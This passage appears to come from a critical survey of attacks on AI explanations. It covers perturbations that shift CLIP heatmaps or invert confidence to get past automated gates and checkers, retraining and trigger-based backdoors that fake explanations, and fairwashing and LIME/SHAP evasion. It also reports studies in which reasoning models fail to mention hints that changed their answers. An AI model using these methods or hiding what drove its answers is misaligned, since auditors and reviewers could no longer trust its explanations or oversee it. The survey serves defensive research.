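Babadi and Karimipour ran X-Shift on pictures from ImageNet, MS-COCO and Flickr30k. They took the k highest-scoring patches before and after the attack and computed the intersection over union (IoU), the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. If m of the k patches stay in the top k, the IoU is m/(2k − m), so the share that stays is 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). The third column below gives this share, which is approximate because it is calculated from their average IoUs. The last column compares the whole-picture embeddings before and after the attack.

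| Pictures and model | IoU | Top patches kept | Cosine similarity of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.487 | 66% | 0.805 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 0.450 | 62% | 0.807 |
| ImageNet, ViT-L/14 | 0.551 | 71% | 0.948 |
| MS-COCO, ViT-B/16 | 0.611 | 76% | 0.977 |
| MS-COCO, ViT-B/32 | 0.556 | 71% | 0.953 |
| MS-COCO, ViT-L/14 | 0.583 | 74% | 0.962 |
| Flickr30k, ViT-B/16 | 0.841 | 91% | 0.935 |
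| Flickr30k, ViT-B/32 | 0.867 | 93% | 0.974 |
| Flickr30k, ViT-L/14 | 0.727 | 84% | 0.933 |

The effect is partial and varies widely. On ImageNet, the attack replaced roughly a third of the top patches, while on Flickr30k with ViT-B/32 it replaced about one in fourteen. Babadi and Karimipour conclude that an attacker can manipulate the explanations "arbitrarily", which is a much stronger claim than these numbers support. They give no figures for random noise of the same size, so it isn't clear how much of the movement comes from the attack's design.

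It is also unclear which heatmap they measured. They compute IoU on the map for "a target concept". If that concept is the attacker's text, the IoU figures are for the "ground" heatmap, but a reviewer checking the label "bench" would normally see the "bench" heatmap.

The evidence that the labels stayed the same is weaker than it looks. The largest change in any class probability was 0.004 on ImageNet and rounded to zero in most other cases. But in a separate comparison in the paper, ordinary attacks changed the label while moving the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. This is probably because the printed prediction term leaves out the temperature. Leaving it out pushes the probabilities close together, as in the example of the two cartoon captions, so even a change of label barely moves them. Babadi and Karimipour don't report what share of labels stayed the same in the main experiment,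 or how many pictures they used. The prediction term encourages the original label but cannot guarantee it, and the printed algorithm returns the last picture without checking its label.

The attack sometimes changed the whole-picture embedding too. The cosine similarity of 0.805 on ImageNet corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees, so the attack there also disturbed the class token, which the prediction does depend on.

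### Other models and ordinary attacks

An uploader may not know which version of CLIP a platform runs, so Babadi and Karimipour built perturbations on one model and tested them on the others. By the same conversion, 74% to 92% of the top patches stayed the same on the other models, compared with 61% to 73% on the model used to build the perturbation. Perturbations from ViT-B/32 transferred best, with 74% of the top patches unchanged on ViT-B/16, close to the 73% on ViT-B/32 itself. Those from ViT-L/14 had little effect on the other two models.

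They also show examples where the perturbation changes heatmaps from three other explanation methods. One of these is RISE, which covers parts of a picture at random and records the effect on the score. They give no measurements for these methods and describe the maps as diffuse even for unaltered pictures. Zhao and colleagues also found that RISE performed worst in their visual comparison of explanations for CLIP. The examples are therefore weak evidence that the attack works across explanation methods.

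Attacks designed to change a label can also move heatmaps. Babadi and Karimipour compared X-Shift with four versions of two standard attacks, single-step FGSM and multi-step PGD. They used a picture of an aeroplane with ViT-L/14 and one of a cat with ViT-B/32.

| | IoU, aeroplane | IoU, cat | Label | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard attacks | 0.15–0.20 | 0.06–0.38 | Changed every time | 128/255 |
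| X-Shift | 0.23 | 0.50 | Kept both times | 4/255 |

The standard attacks moved the heatmap further in every case, but X-Shift kept the label and used a limit 32 times smaller, 4/255 instead of 128/255. A change of 128/255 is half of a pixel's full range and would be obvious. Because the limits differ so much, the comparison doesn't show how far a standard attack would move the heatmap at 4/255, and two examples are too few to generalise from.

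### Which part of the attack does the work

To find out whether each part of the loss matters, Babadi and Karimipour ran the attack with some terms removed:

| Terms in the loss | IoU | Largest probability change | Similarity to target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.786 | 0.000066 | 0.2406 |
| Explanation term only | 0.818 | 0.000060 | 0.2405 |
| Prediction and patch terms only | 0.724 | 0.000540 | 0.2364 |

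A lower IoU means a larger shift, so in the table the variant without the explanation term moved the heatmap most. The text describes that variant's shift as minimal and attributes the largest shift to the explanation term. It also says that removing the prediction terms raised the probability change to 0.000540, but in the table that figure belongs to the variant that keeps them. Swapping the labels of the last two rows would resolve both contradictions but create another, since the explanation term would then produce the lowest similarity to the target text.

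The numbers may be correct but misinterpreted. The explanation term raises the scores of the patches that already match the target text best and lowers the others. If the IoU refers to the heatmap for that text, this widens the gap between the patches but keeps the same ones on top. The patch term acts on every patch and could reorder them. On that reading, the explanation term contributes little to the measured shift, although it is the part of the loss that is supposed to redirect the heatmap.

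### What the attacker needs

Babadi and Karimipour call X-Shift a grey-box attack, in which the attacker has only partial knowledge of the model. Their introduction says that the attack needs no access to the model's parameters or architecture. In their threat model, however, the attacker has gradients, and computing those normally requires a copy of the model. A copy of CLIP is easy to get because its weights are public. If a platform had retrained CLIP privately, the attack would be much harder, since the attacker would have to craft the image on another model and rely on it transferring.

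They tested no human reviewers. They base their statement that people cannot see the perturbation on example pictures, and their account of a radiologist misled by a shifted heatmap is hypothetical. Zhao and colleagues ran a small study with unaltered heatmaps, in which 34 people guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher. Accuracy rose from 67.6% without heatmaps to 80.0% with them. Everyone did the round without heatmaps first, so practice may account for some of the gain.

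### Keeping the answer and changing the confidence

Reviewers and routing rules also use a model's confidence. Earlier researchers had manipulated the confidence of image classifiers without changing their labels. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked the confidence of models that write answers to questions about pictures. They applied a much stricter check, requiring the entire answer to stay identical, character for character.

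The researchers tested four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions, using 1,000 questions for each of the twelve combinations. The model had answered half of these correctly. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. It lowered the model's confidence if the answer was correct and raised it if the answer was wrong, while every word of the answer had to stay clearly more likely than any alternative. The researchers then had the model answer again from the altered picture. Of 12,000 answers, 11,959 stayed identical, and the researchers excluded the rest.

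They attacked seven ways of estimating confidence. One uses the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Others use small classifiers, called probes, that predict from the model's internal numbers whether the answer is right. They measured the quality of each estimate by its AUROC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before the attack, the median AUROC across the seven estimates was between 0.72 and 0.83 in every combination. Afterwards, it was at most 0.09, which means that wrong answers usually got higher confidence than correct ones. The AUROC fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 pairings of an estimate with a combination, and ended at 0.52 in the other.

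This attacker knows which answers are correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested one who doesn't, and who lowers all high confidence and raises all low confidence. They ran this attack on two of the seven estimates, and it reduced the AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46. In moderation, the attacker who knows the correct answers is quite realistic, because someone who uploads a hateful drawing usually knows the right verdict. The uploader wants low confidence when the model correctly answers "hateful", so that a reviewer doubts the answer, and high confidence when it wrongly answers "not hateful", so that the post never reaches a reviewer.

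Even when the model's answer stays the same, the probabilities of the words it did not choose can change. The researchers therefore repeated the attack with a limit on how far the whole probability distribution could shift at each word. With a limit of 0.2 nats (a unit of difference between distributions), 62% of the effect on one probe remained on average, and its AUROC stayed below 0.5 in all twelve combinations. With a limit of 0.05 nats, 36% remained, and only four combinations stayed below 0.5. Part of the confidence signal thus depends on the probabilities of the unchosen words, but the attack doesn't rely entirely on changing them.

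They then simulated a gate, a rule that accepts confident answers and rejects the others or refers them to a person. They set it to accept 10% of wrong answers on unaltered pictures. An attack aimed at a different confidence estimate switched between 4% and 85% of the wrong answers from rejected to accepted, depending on the combination. The worst case was the model InternVL on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accepting every answer there would give 90% accuracy at the model's natural error rate. The gate raised accuracy among accepted answers to 96% on unaltered pictures, but under attack it fell to 65%. The gate did worse than no gate in eight of the twelve combinations, and in all twelve when the attack targeted the gate itself.

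A second model that checks the first model's answers helps only while the attacker cannot optimise against it. Such checkers had an average AUROC of 0.66 on unaltered pictures. On altered pictures, the average was 0.57 when the attacker had no access to the checker, 0.48 when the attacker could query its scores, and 0.29 when the attacker had its gradients.

The attack requires the answering model's gradients and a separate search for each picture, and its perturbations don't carry over well to other models. Khanmohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes are visible on close inspection. On a standard measure of perceived difference, the average change was about as large as cropping two pixels and resizing the picture. People only checked the correctness labels for 300 answers, so the study measures how the attack affects an automatic gate, not how a reviewer would respond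 to a false confidence score.

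## Changing the model or deceiving the explanation tool

An uploader who alters pictures has to search for a new perturbation for each one. A model supplier or platform operator can avoid this search by altering the system that produces the explanations. The reviewer then sees an ordinary post with its usual label. The explanation tool may be a standard one that nobody has tampered with, but the attacker still decides which reasons it shows.

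### Retraining a model to give false explanations

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took finished image classifiers and trained them a little further with a second term in the loss:

L = L_C + λ L_F.

L_C is the usual penalty for wrong labels, L_F is a penalty for heatmaps that differ from what the attacker wants, and λ sets the balance between them. The attacker needs the weights and a supply of labelled pictures. Heo and colleagues tried four versions of L_F:

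- The location version makes every heatmap highlight a region that the attacker picks in advance, such as the frame around the picture.
- The top-k and centre-mass versions, like Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks of those names, weaken the original highlights or move them elsewhere.
- The swap version exchanges the heatmaps of two classes. In a picture with an elephant and a fire truck, the explanation for "African elephant" then highlights the truck.

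They attacked two explanation methods and three networks that sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes. One method, Grad-CAM, weights the activity in a late layer of the network by its gradients. The other, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the score for a class back through the network one layer at a time.

Top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the model ranks the correct label first, fell by about 2 percentage points. Top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct label is among the first five, fell by about 1 point. The largest top-1 loss was 3.1 points, from 76.1% to 73.0%.

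The researchers counted a test picture as a success if its heatmap came close enough to the goal, using thresholds they had set themselves. On 10,000 pictures, the first three versions succeeded 67% to nearly 100% of the time against Grad-CAM and 27% to nearly 100% of the time against LRP. The swap succeeded on about 95% of 200 composite pictures for one network with LRP, but almost never for another, DenseNet121.

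Since similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same predictions, the retrained models may have changed many more labels than these losses suggest.

Heo and colleagues also checked whether the retrained model still relied on the same parts of a picture. They disturbed pictures piece by piece, starting with the pieces that the original heatmap ranked highest, and the outputs of the original and retrained models fell almost identically. When they used the retrained model's heatmap to set the order instead, the outputs fell less than with a random order. This suggests that retraining had hardly changed which parts the model relied on and that the new heatmap was wrong, although the published comparison covers only one network and one version of the attack.

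The attack works best against the explanation method it was built for. Models retrained to fool Grad-CAM often still gave roughly normal LRP heatmaps. SmoothGrad, the averaging method, was much harder to fool, and producing a visually convincing result lowered the model's top-5 accuracy by about 10 points. Adding small random changes to the weights did not expose or undo the manipulation.

### Hiding one feature or a list of words

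An operator with a biased model may only need to hide one column of a table. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, retrained small networks with the loss

L′ = L + (α/n) Σ |∂L/∂x_j|,

where x_j is the sensitive feature, such as gender, and the sum runs over all n people in the training data. The extra term penalises the model wherever a small change in x_j would change the loss. They used α = 3 and 100 rounds of training.

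They tested the attack on four datasets, covering income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. It lowered the sensitive feature's rank under all six explanation methods they tried, including LIME and SHAP, even though the penalty applies only to gradients. In census data used to predict income, SHAP ranked gender among the five most important features for about 3,800 people before retraining and for almost nobody afterward. For LIME, the number fell from about 4,000 to 29.

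Test accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points, and between 7% and 19% of people in the test data got a different label, so the predictions changed more than the phrase "little change in accuracy" in the paper's abstract suggests. An auditor who had saved the old model's decisions would notice the different labels.

It is also unclear how much the retrained models still used the hidden feature. A function can be flat at "female" and flat at "male" and still jump in between, so a slope of zero at both values is weak evidence that the model ignores the feature. Dimanov and colleagues favour this account, because the retrained models were more accurate than models for which they had held the sensitive feature constant. But integrated gradients and the researchers' version of SHAP add up slopes along a path, so they should detect such a jump. The low scores from these two methods suggest that some models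 did depend less on the feature. These models may have inferred it from other columns instead, as the researchers consider possible. Being a husband or a wife, for example, reveals a person's gender.

Dimanov and colleagues also used partial dependence plots as evidence, which show the average prediction as one feature varies. These plots are not a safe check against a deliberate attacker, because a model can be modified to make them mislead as well, using a method that Xin, Hooker and Huang describe in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*.

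For text, a platform might highlight words by their attention weights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, drew up a list of forbidden words and trained models with the penalty

R = −λ log(1 − A),

where A is the share of attention on those words. The penalty is 0.69λ when the forbidden words get half of the attention and only about 0.001λ when they get a thousandth.

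In the main test, a model read a short biography and predicted whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers strengthened this pattern by removing nine in ten of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons, so that words like "she" and "Mr" became useful clues. An ordinary network put 50% of its attention on these words and was 96.4% accurate. With the penalty, the attention fell to 0.08% and the accuracy didn't change. The same design reached only 93.3% when it had no access to gender words, so the manipulated model presumably still used them.

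It could do so because the network mixes information between neighbouring words before it applies the attention weights. In a related task, identifying a person's gender from pronouns, the researchers set the attention on every pronoun to zero after training. The network was still right over 99% of the time, while the accuracy of a simpler model without this mixing fell to about 50%. During training, the simpler model had compensated for low attention by enlarging the numbers that represent the forbidden words. For example, a weight of 0.01 on a value of 50 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a value of 1.

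Pruthi and colleagues then showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students. The students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the highlights came from the original attention weights, and 0% when they came from the manipulated weights. They rated how well the highlights captured the model's reasons at 3.00 out of 4 for the original weights and 2.67 for the manipulated ones. Three people is a very small sample, but they agreed with one another almost perfectly.

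The attack failed for small networks when the forbidden words carried nearly all the information. In one test, the researchers forbade every word of a film review and left only an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia. One small network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%, while the larger BERT model's stayed at about 91%.

### Freedom outside the data

Retraining finds a model with false explanations by trial and error. A simple example shows why there are so many such models to find. Suppose x₁ is 1 when a post contains an insult and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 when it mentions a group and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the two are always equal in the data, so every post has both or neither. A sound classifier might be g = x₁. Now take any number c and define

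g̃ = x₁ + c(x₂ − x₁).

For every post in the data, x₂ − x₁ = 0, so g̃ and g give exactly the same score. But the gradient of g is (1, 0), while the gradient of g̃ is (1 − c, c). With c = 0, the explanation credits only the insult. With c = 0.5, it splits the credit evenly, and with c = 1, it credits only the mention of a group. No test on the available posts can tell these models apart, but a test on a post with an insult and no mention of a group could.

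*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) uses the same trick in an example about a hypothetical bank. The bank's loan model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, with both features on comparable scales. The bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, so a chart of their relative sizes makes the model seem to use only financial information.

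In fact, the income and tax terms nearly cancel. For an income of 2, they contribute 800.2 and −800, which leaves the same 0.2 as before. Gender keeps its weight of 0.9 because it can't be calculated from the other columns, but it looks negligible next to the other two weights. The disguise works only while the relation between income and tax is exact, because an error of 0.01 in someone's tax figure would shift the score by 10 and overwhelm the rest of it.

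The general theorem extends this to curved data and complicated models. An input consists of D numbers, but real data usually fill only a surface S with far fewer dimensions, d. In the example with insults and groups, D is 2 and S is the line x₁ = x₂, so d is 1. A model's scores on S determine its slopes along S, but they leave its slopes in all other directions open. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier g with bounded slopes and any target explanation t, another classifier g̃ exists such that, for every x in S,

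- the scores are identical: g̃(x) = g(x);
- the mean squared difference between the explanation of g̃ and t(x) is at most d/D.

The bound comes from counting directions. The researchers rescale the explanations so that every entry is between −0.5 and 0.5. The attacker has no control in the d directions along the surface, where each squared error can be as large as 1, but can match the target exactly in the other D − d directions. A CIFAR-10 picture has D = 3,072, so if real pictures varied in only 30 directions (an invented figure), the mean squared error would be below 0.01.

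The theorem covers plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and one version of LRP. It shows that a suitable function exists, but not that training can find it or that a network of a given size can represent it. Anders and colleagues therefore also trained networks on three datasets of small images. Their loss penalised differences between the old and new outputs, and between the heatmap and a target shaped like the number 42.

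The heatmaps for new test pictures closely resembled the target, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The outputs differed from the original model's by a mean squared error of about 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single retrained model fooled three gradient-based explanation methods. This result is stronger than Heo and colleagues' because the training aimed to preserve the output for each picture, not just the overall accuracy.

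The attacker loses this freedom if an auditor discards the part of the explanation that lies outside the directions the data occupy. In the two-feature example, that turns (1 − c, c) into (½, ½) for every c. This makes the explanation stable, but the auditor can no longer use it to tell whether the model uses the insult or the group. For large photographs, working out which directions the data occupy is also difficult and takes a lot of computation.

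### Recognising the tool's probes

LIME and SHAP explain a model using only its outputs on altered copies of an item, so an attacker who can recognise these copies can return misleading outputs for them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built such an attack in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They imagine the attacker as a company that lets a regulator query its model but not inspect it, while the regulator runs a genuine version of the explanation tool.

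The copies are easy to recognise because they often describe impossible people. For a table, LIME adds random noise to every column, so a defendant might have 2.7 prior convictions. SHAP replaces some columns with typical values and keeps the others, which could produce a 19-year-old who has spent 20 years in prison. When Slack and colleagues plotted real defendants' records alongside LIME's copies, the two groups were clearly separate even in two dimensions.

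The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker takes real records, makes altered copies in the same way as the tool, and trains a detector to tell them apart. Slack and colleagues used a random forest, a standard classifier made of many decision trees.
2. The attacker combines two models. If the detector classifies an input as real, the system uses the biased model f. Otherwise it uses a harmless model ψ that ignores race and gender.
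3. The regulator asks for an explanation of a real decision. The biased model made the decision, but ψ answers nearly all the tool's queries, so the tool describes ψ.

The tool accurately summarizes the answers it receives, but those answers come from a different model than the one that makes decisions about real people. The basis for those decisions has not changed.

Slack and colleagues made f as biased as possible by having it decide by race alone or gender alone. The harmless model used a decoy, either a meaningless extra column or, for the credit data, the size of loan payments relative to income. The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation, and how often the combined system made the same prediction as f on new records.

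| Data | Sensitive feature | Displaced in LIME | Displaced in SHAP | Same prediction, LIME attack | Same prediction, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 defendants) | Race | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 communities) | Race | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit (1,000 applicants) | Gender | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The attack is close to perfect against LIME. Against SHAP, it changes between 9% and 25% of the predictions, so it only partly qualifies as an attack that leaves predictions unchanged. The detector must have mistaken the people whose predictions changed for probes, because the system departs from f only when it detects a probe. When 25% of predictions change, the system agrees with f 75% of the time, which is much less impressive given that a coin toss would agree about half the time.

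SHAP was also more resistant when the harmless model used two decoys at once. The attack then displaced race in only 67% of cases for COMPAS and 71% for Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues think SHAP spreads the credit over several features when no single one stands out, because its scores must add up to a fixed total.

The attack depends on the quality of the detector, measured by its F1 score. Missed probes and false alarms both lower this score, and a perfect detector scores 1. LIME gave correct explanations until the detector was fairly good, but was very vulnerable once F1 passed 0.8. The attack began to fool SHAP at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector completely hid the bias from it. The attacker also has to know which tool the auditor will use, because a system built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. The tool's exact settings mattered much less.

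In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. They then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping each tool would make up for the other's weakness. The combined score stayed accurate until F1 reached about 0.75 and then declined gradually.

That is a modest improvement, and the test favoured the combination because Chauhan and colleagues attacked it only with detectors built for LIME or SHAP alone. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. Multiplication also has a weakness, because the combined score is zero if either tool gives race a score of zero. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) instead looks for the abnormal behaviour itself, which reduced the attack's effect on several datasets.

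These experiments used tabular data. For text, one of LIME's copies of the invented post about immigrants might read "Immigrants vermin. them out our". A detector could probably learn to recognise such fragments, but real users also write in fragments, so the system would use the wrong model for some of their posts.

### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

A supplier may prefer a model that almost always gives accurate explanations, so that the platform notices nothing odd when testing it. In *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023) trained image classifiers with backdoors triggered by a small mark in the picture. Anyone who knows the mark can add it to an upload.

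The researchers started with a network that classified CIFAR-10 pictures with 91.9% accuracy and trained it further on a mixture of clean and marked pictures. The loss favored keeping the original explanation for clean pictures and producing the attacker's chosen explanation for marked ones. The mark was a white square with a black border that covered 1.6% of the picture.

Only the first of the three variants is an explanation-manipulation attack in the sense that it leaves the prediction unchanged. The last column applies each variant to the drawing of rats climbing out of a suitcase.

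| Variant | Prediction for a marked picture | Explanation for a marked picture | The drawing with the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling | Unchanged | Attacker's choice | "Hateful", with the suitcase highlighted |
| Red herring | Attacker's choice | Attacker's choice | "Not hateful", with the suitcase highlighted |
| Full disguise | Attacker's choice | Same as without the mark | "Not hateful", with the rats highlighted |

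In the fooling variant, accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 91% to 92%, and the mark reliably produced the target heatmap, a square. But accuracy on marked pictures was only 82% to 89%, depending on the explanation method and how the researchers measured similarity. So the mark changed at least a few labels in every hundred, even though the attack is meant to change none. In another test, one model responded to four different marks, each of which produced its own heatmap.

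The other two variants change the prediction much more reliably. With these, 99% to 100% of marked pictures from other classes were labelled "automobile", while accuracy on clean pictures stayed at about 91% to 92%. In the red-herring attack, the heatmap could show a fixed shape, meaningless noise or an inversion of the original. A reviewer would probably notice a square, but noise may look like an ordinary failure of the explanation tool.

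Like retraining, a backdoor works best against the explanation method the supplier targeted. When Noppel and colleagues trained a model to fool plain gradients, the mean squared error from the target heatmap was 0.12 for gradients but over 1.5 for Grad-CAM and for a method based on LRP. They also fooled all three methods at once, with errors of 0.03 to 0.05, but accuracy on marked pictures then fell to 80%. A supplier who doesn't know which method the platform uses would have to accept such a loss of accuracy or guess the method.

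Adding noise to the pictures was a poor defence, because as the researchers added more, the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed long before the red-herring attack did. SmoothGrad weakened the attack slightly, but when the researchers included SmoothGrad in the training, the attack worked again, with about 90% accuracy on both clean and marked pictures. Heo and colleagues' difficulty with SmoothGrad therefore looks like a limit of their particular attack, which was trained against plain gradients.

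### Acceptable reasons from a substitute model

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and replace the explanation with a more presentable one. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "fairwashing", which also covers the attacks on LIME and SHAP and the invented bank's tax column. The paper uses a method called rationalisation, in which the operator builds a second, simpler model that mostly agrees with the real one but is fairer, and presents it as the explanation.

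Their software, LaundryML, writes the substitute as a rule list. This is a series of if-then rules in which the first one that applies decides the case, such as "if savings exceed 5,000, approve; otherwise, if employed for two years, approve; otherwise, refuse". The software first records the real model's decisions for a group of people. It then searches for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λK.

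Disagreement is the share of decisions on which the list differs from the real model, and K is the number of rules. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. After finding the best list, the software excludes one of that list's conditions and searches again, which gives the operator many lists to choose from.

The two main goals conflict because unfairness here depends only on the decisions, so a rule list that reproduced every decision would be exactly as unfair as the real model. Suppose the real model approves 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a gap of 30 points. A rule list that approves 20 more of the women has a gap of only 10 points and still agrees with the model on 180 of 200 decisions, or 90%. An auditor who sees the 90% may think the explanation is good, but the 20 decisions it gets wrong are all for women whom the model refused.

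Aïvodji and colleagues tested LaundryML on census income data and reoffending records. They found rule lists that agreed closely with the real models but were considerably less unfair. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) similarly argue in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can match a model's predictions well without reflecting its biases. Their study with domain experts showed that such explanations can mislead people into trusting a problematic model.

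An auditor who checks the rule list on people outside the group it was built for may not catch the operator. In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues found that the substitutes can also work for those people.

LaundryML can also produce a separate list for a single decision, based on similar cases. That version is harder to catch because the list only has to give the right answer for one person, and a rejected applicant would have nothing to compare it with. Le Merrer and Tredan (2020) reach a similar conclusion about explanations from any model that users can only query remotely. They show that false explanations must contradict one another for some inputs, but users can find the contradictions only by asking for more than one explanation.

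## When the explanation is written text

An attacker who wants to falsify a heatmap or a feature score has to distort the calculation behind it. A language model usually writes a rationale word by word, like any other text, without such a calculation, so the wording can change for reasons unrelated to the decision. How freely it can change depends on whether the model writes the rationale before or after deciding.

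### Deciding first or writing first

In the decide-then-explain (or predict-then-explain) design, the label y for a post x comes before the explanation e:

x → y, then (x, y) → e.

An operator can therefore ask for a shorter rationale, or one that never mentions the author's account, and the label stays "hateful". Repeating the same request can also produce a different rationale, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The rationale may still be accurate, but nothing in the design ensures that it is.

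In the explain-then-decide design, the reasoning c comes first and can affect the label:

x → c, then (x, c) → y.

If someone inserted "this is a quotation from a history book" into the reasoning, the model might switch its label from "hateful" to "not hateful". But very different reasoning can also lead to the same label, because several lines of reasoning may support "hateful" and because the model can still read the post itself, so it may reach that label regardless of the reasoning.

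Many current systems combine the two designs. The model writes a long chain of thought, reaches an answer and then adds a short justification for the user. A reviewer may see only the justification.

A fluent explanation doesn't show what the label depended on. A model can write "The post compares immigrants to vermin" even if it relied only on the word "immigrants". Researchers often overlook this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers in its sample treat chain-of-thought as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

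### An attack on written answers about pictures

Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, attacked systems that answer a question about a photograph and add a sentence of explanation. DistilGPT2, a small language model, wrote the answer and then the explanation. The questions came from VQA-X and A-OKVQA, two collections that include explanations written by people.

Their software changed questions by replacing words with synonyms, preferring the most fluent results. It rejected any version that scored below 0.8 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to the original. It changed photographs by removing a whole object and filling the gap with generated background. It chose an object that the human explanation mentioned but neither the question nor the answer did. For example, if the question was "Is this an old photo?" and the explanation mentioned a man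 in modern clothes, the software could remove the man.

The researchers scored the explanations with standard measures such as BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. For the edited photographs, they also scored correctness, detail and context. These scores show whether an explanation resembles a good answer, so they are closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. They also make the photo attack look more effective than it is, because a model that rightly stops mentioning the man once he has been removed from the photograph matches the human explanation less well.

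Rewording the question had a small effect. It lowered one BLEU score by 4% on VQA-X and METEOR, a similar measure, by 1.9% on A-OKVQA, compared with a simple baseline that made one noun plural. Removing objects had a larger effect. The table compares it with DR and SSP, two existing attacks that alter pixels. The three explanation scores cover only cases where the answer was correct.

| Photographs and attack | Correctness | Detail | Context | Accuracy of answers |
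|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X, DR | 3.03 | 1.97 | 3.26 | 74.1% |
| VQA-X, SSP | 2.98 | 1.97 | 3.19 | 72.6% |
| VQA-X, object removed | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.57 | 70.1% |
| A-OKVQA, DR | 3.09 | 2.17 | 3.44 | 36.8% |
| A-OKVQA, SSP | 3.00 | 2.05 | 3.36 | 38.7% |
| A-OKVQA, object removed | 2.72 | 1.89 | 3.04 | 33.3% |

Counting only correct answers is not the same as counting only unchanged ones. An answer that is correct after the attack may have been wrong before it, and a wrong answer that stayed the same drops out of the count. The scores therefore don't show how often the attack changed the explanation and left the answer alone. The published examples include both outcomes:

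| Question and change | Correct answer | Answer after the change | Explanation after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this room clean?", with "clean" changed to "neat" | Yes | Yes | There is a toilet and a sink |
| "Is this an old photo?", with the people removed | No | No | It is in black and white |
| "Is this at an event?", with "event" changed to "invitational" | Yes | No | There are no people in the picture |
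| "Is this the ocean?", with a dog removed | No | Yes | There are trees and a lake |

In the first two rows, the answer stayed the same but the explanation became wrong, which fits the definition of an explanation-manipulation attack. The explanation in the second row is false, because the photo is in colour, and it would support the opposite answer. These two rows don't show whether the model still relied on the same things as before, because a yes-or-no answer can stay the same for a new reason. In the last two rows, the attack changed the answer, as an ordinary attack on a classifier would.

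To fix this, Yeh and colleagues had GPT-4o write a short piece of background knowledge for each question, added it to the question, and retrained the model to use it. They report more consistent explanations on both collections. Given a note defining cleanliness as the absence of dirt and clutter, the model changed its explanation for the "neat" room to "there is no dirt or clutter on the floor". Given a note about events, it went back to answering "yes" to the "invitational" question.

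The researchers tested the repair only against reworded questions, and it may have had an unrealistic advantage. In both examples the note explains the original word, and in a third the paper says the note came from the unaltered question. A defender who received only the altered question would not have that note. The repaired explanations read better, but the researchers did not test whether the answers depended on dirt or clutter.

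### How often models mention a hint

A model's written reasoning can leave out an important influence on its answer even without an attack. To measure this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the answer changes to C, the hint presumably influenced it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

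Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested models with six kinds of hint. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), the reasoning acknowledged hints the model had used 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so greater length was not a sign of openness. When the researchers trained a model with rewards for exploiting hints, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

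Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds of hint that consisted of text changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. It also varied with the hint:

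| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
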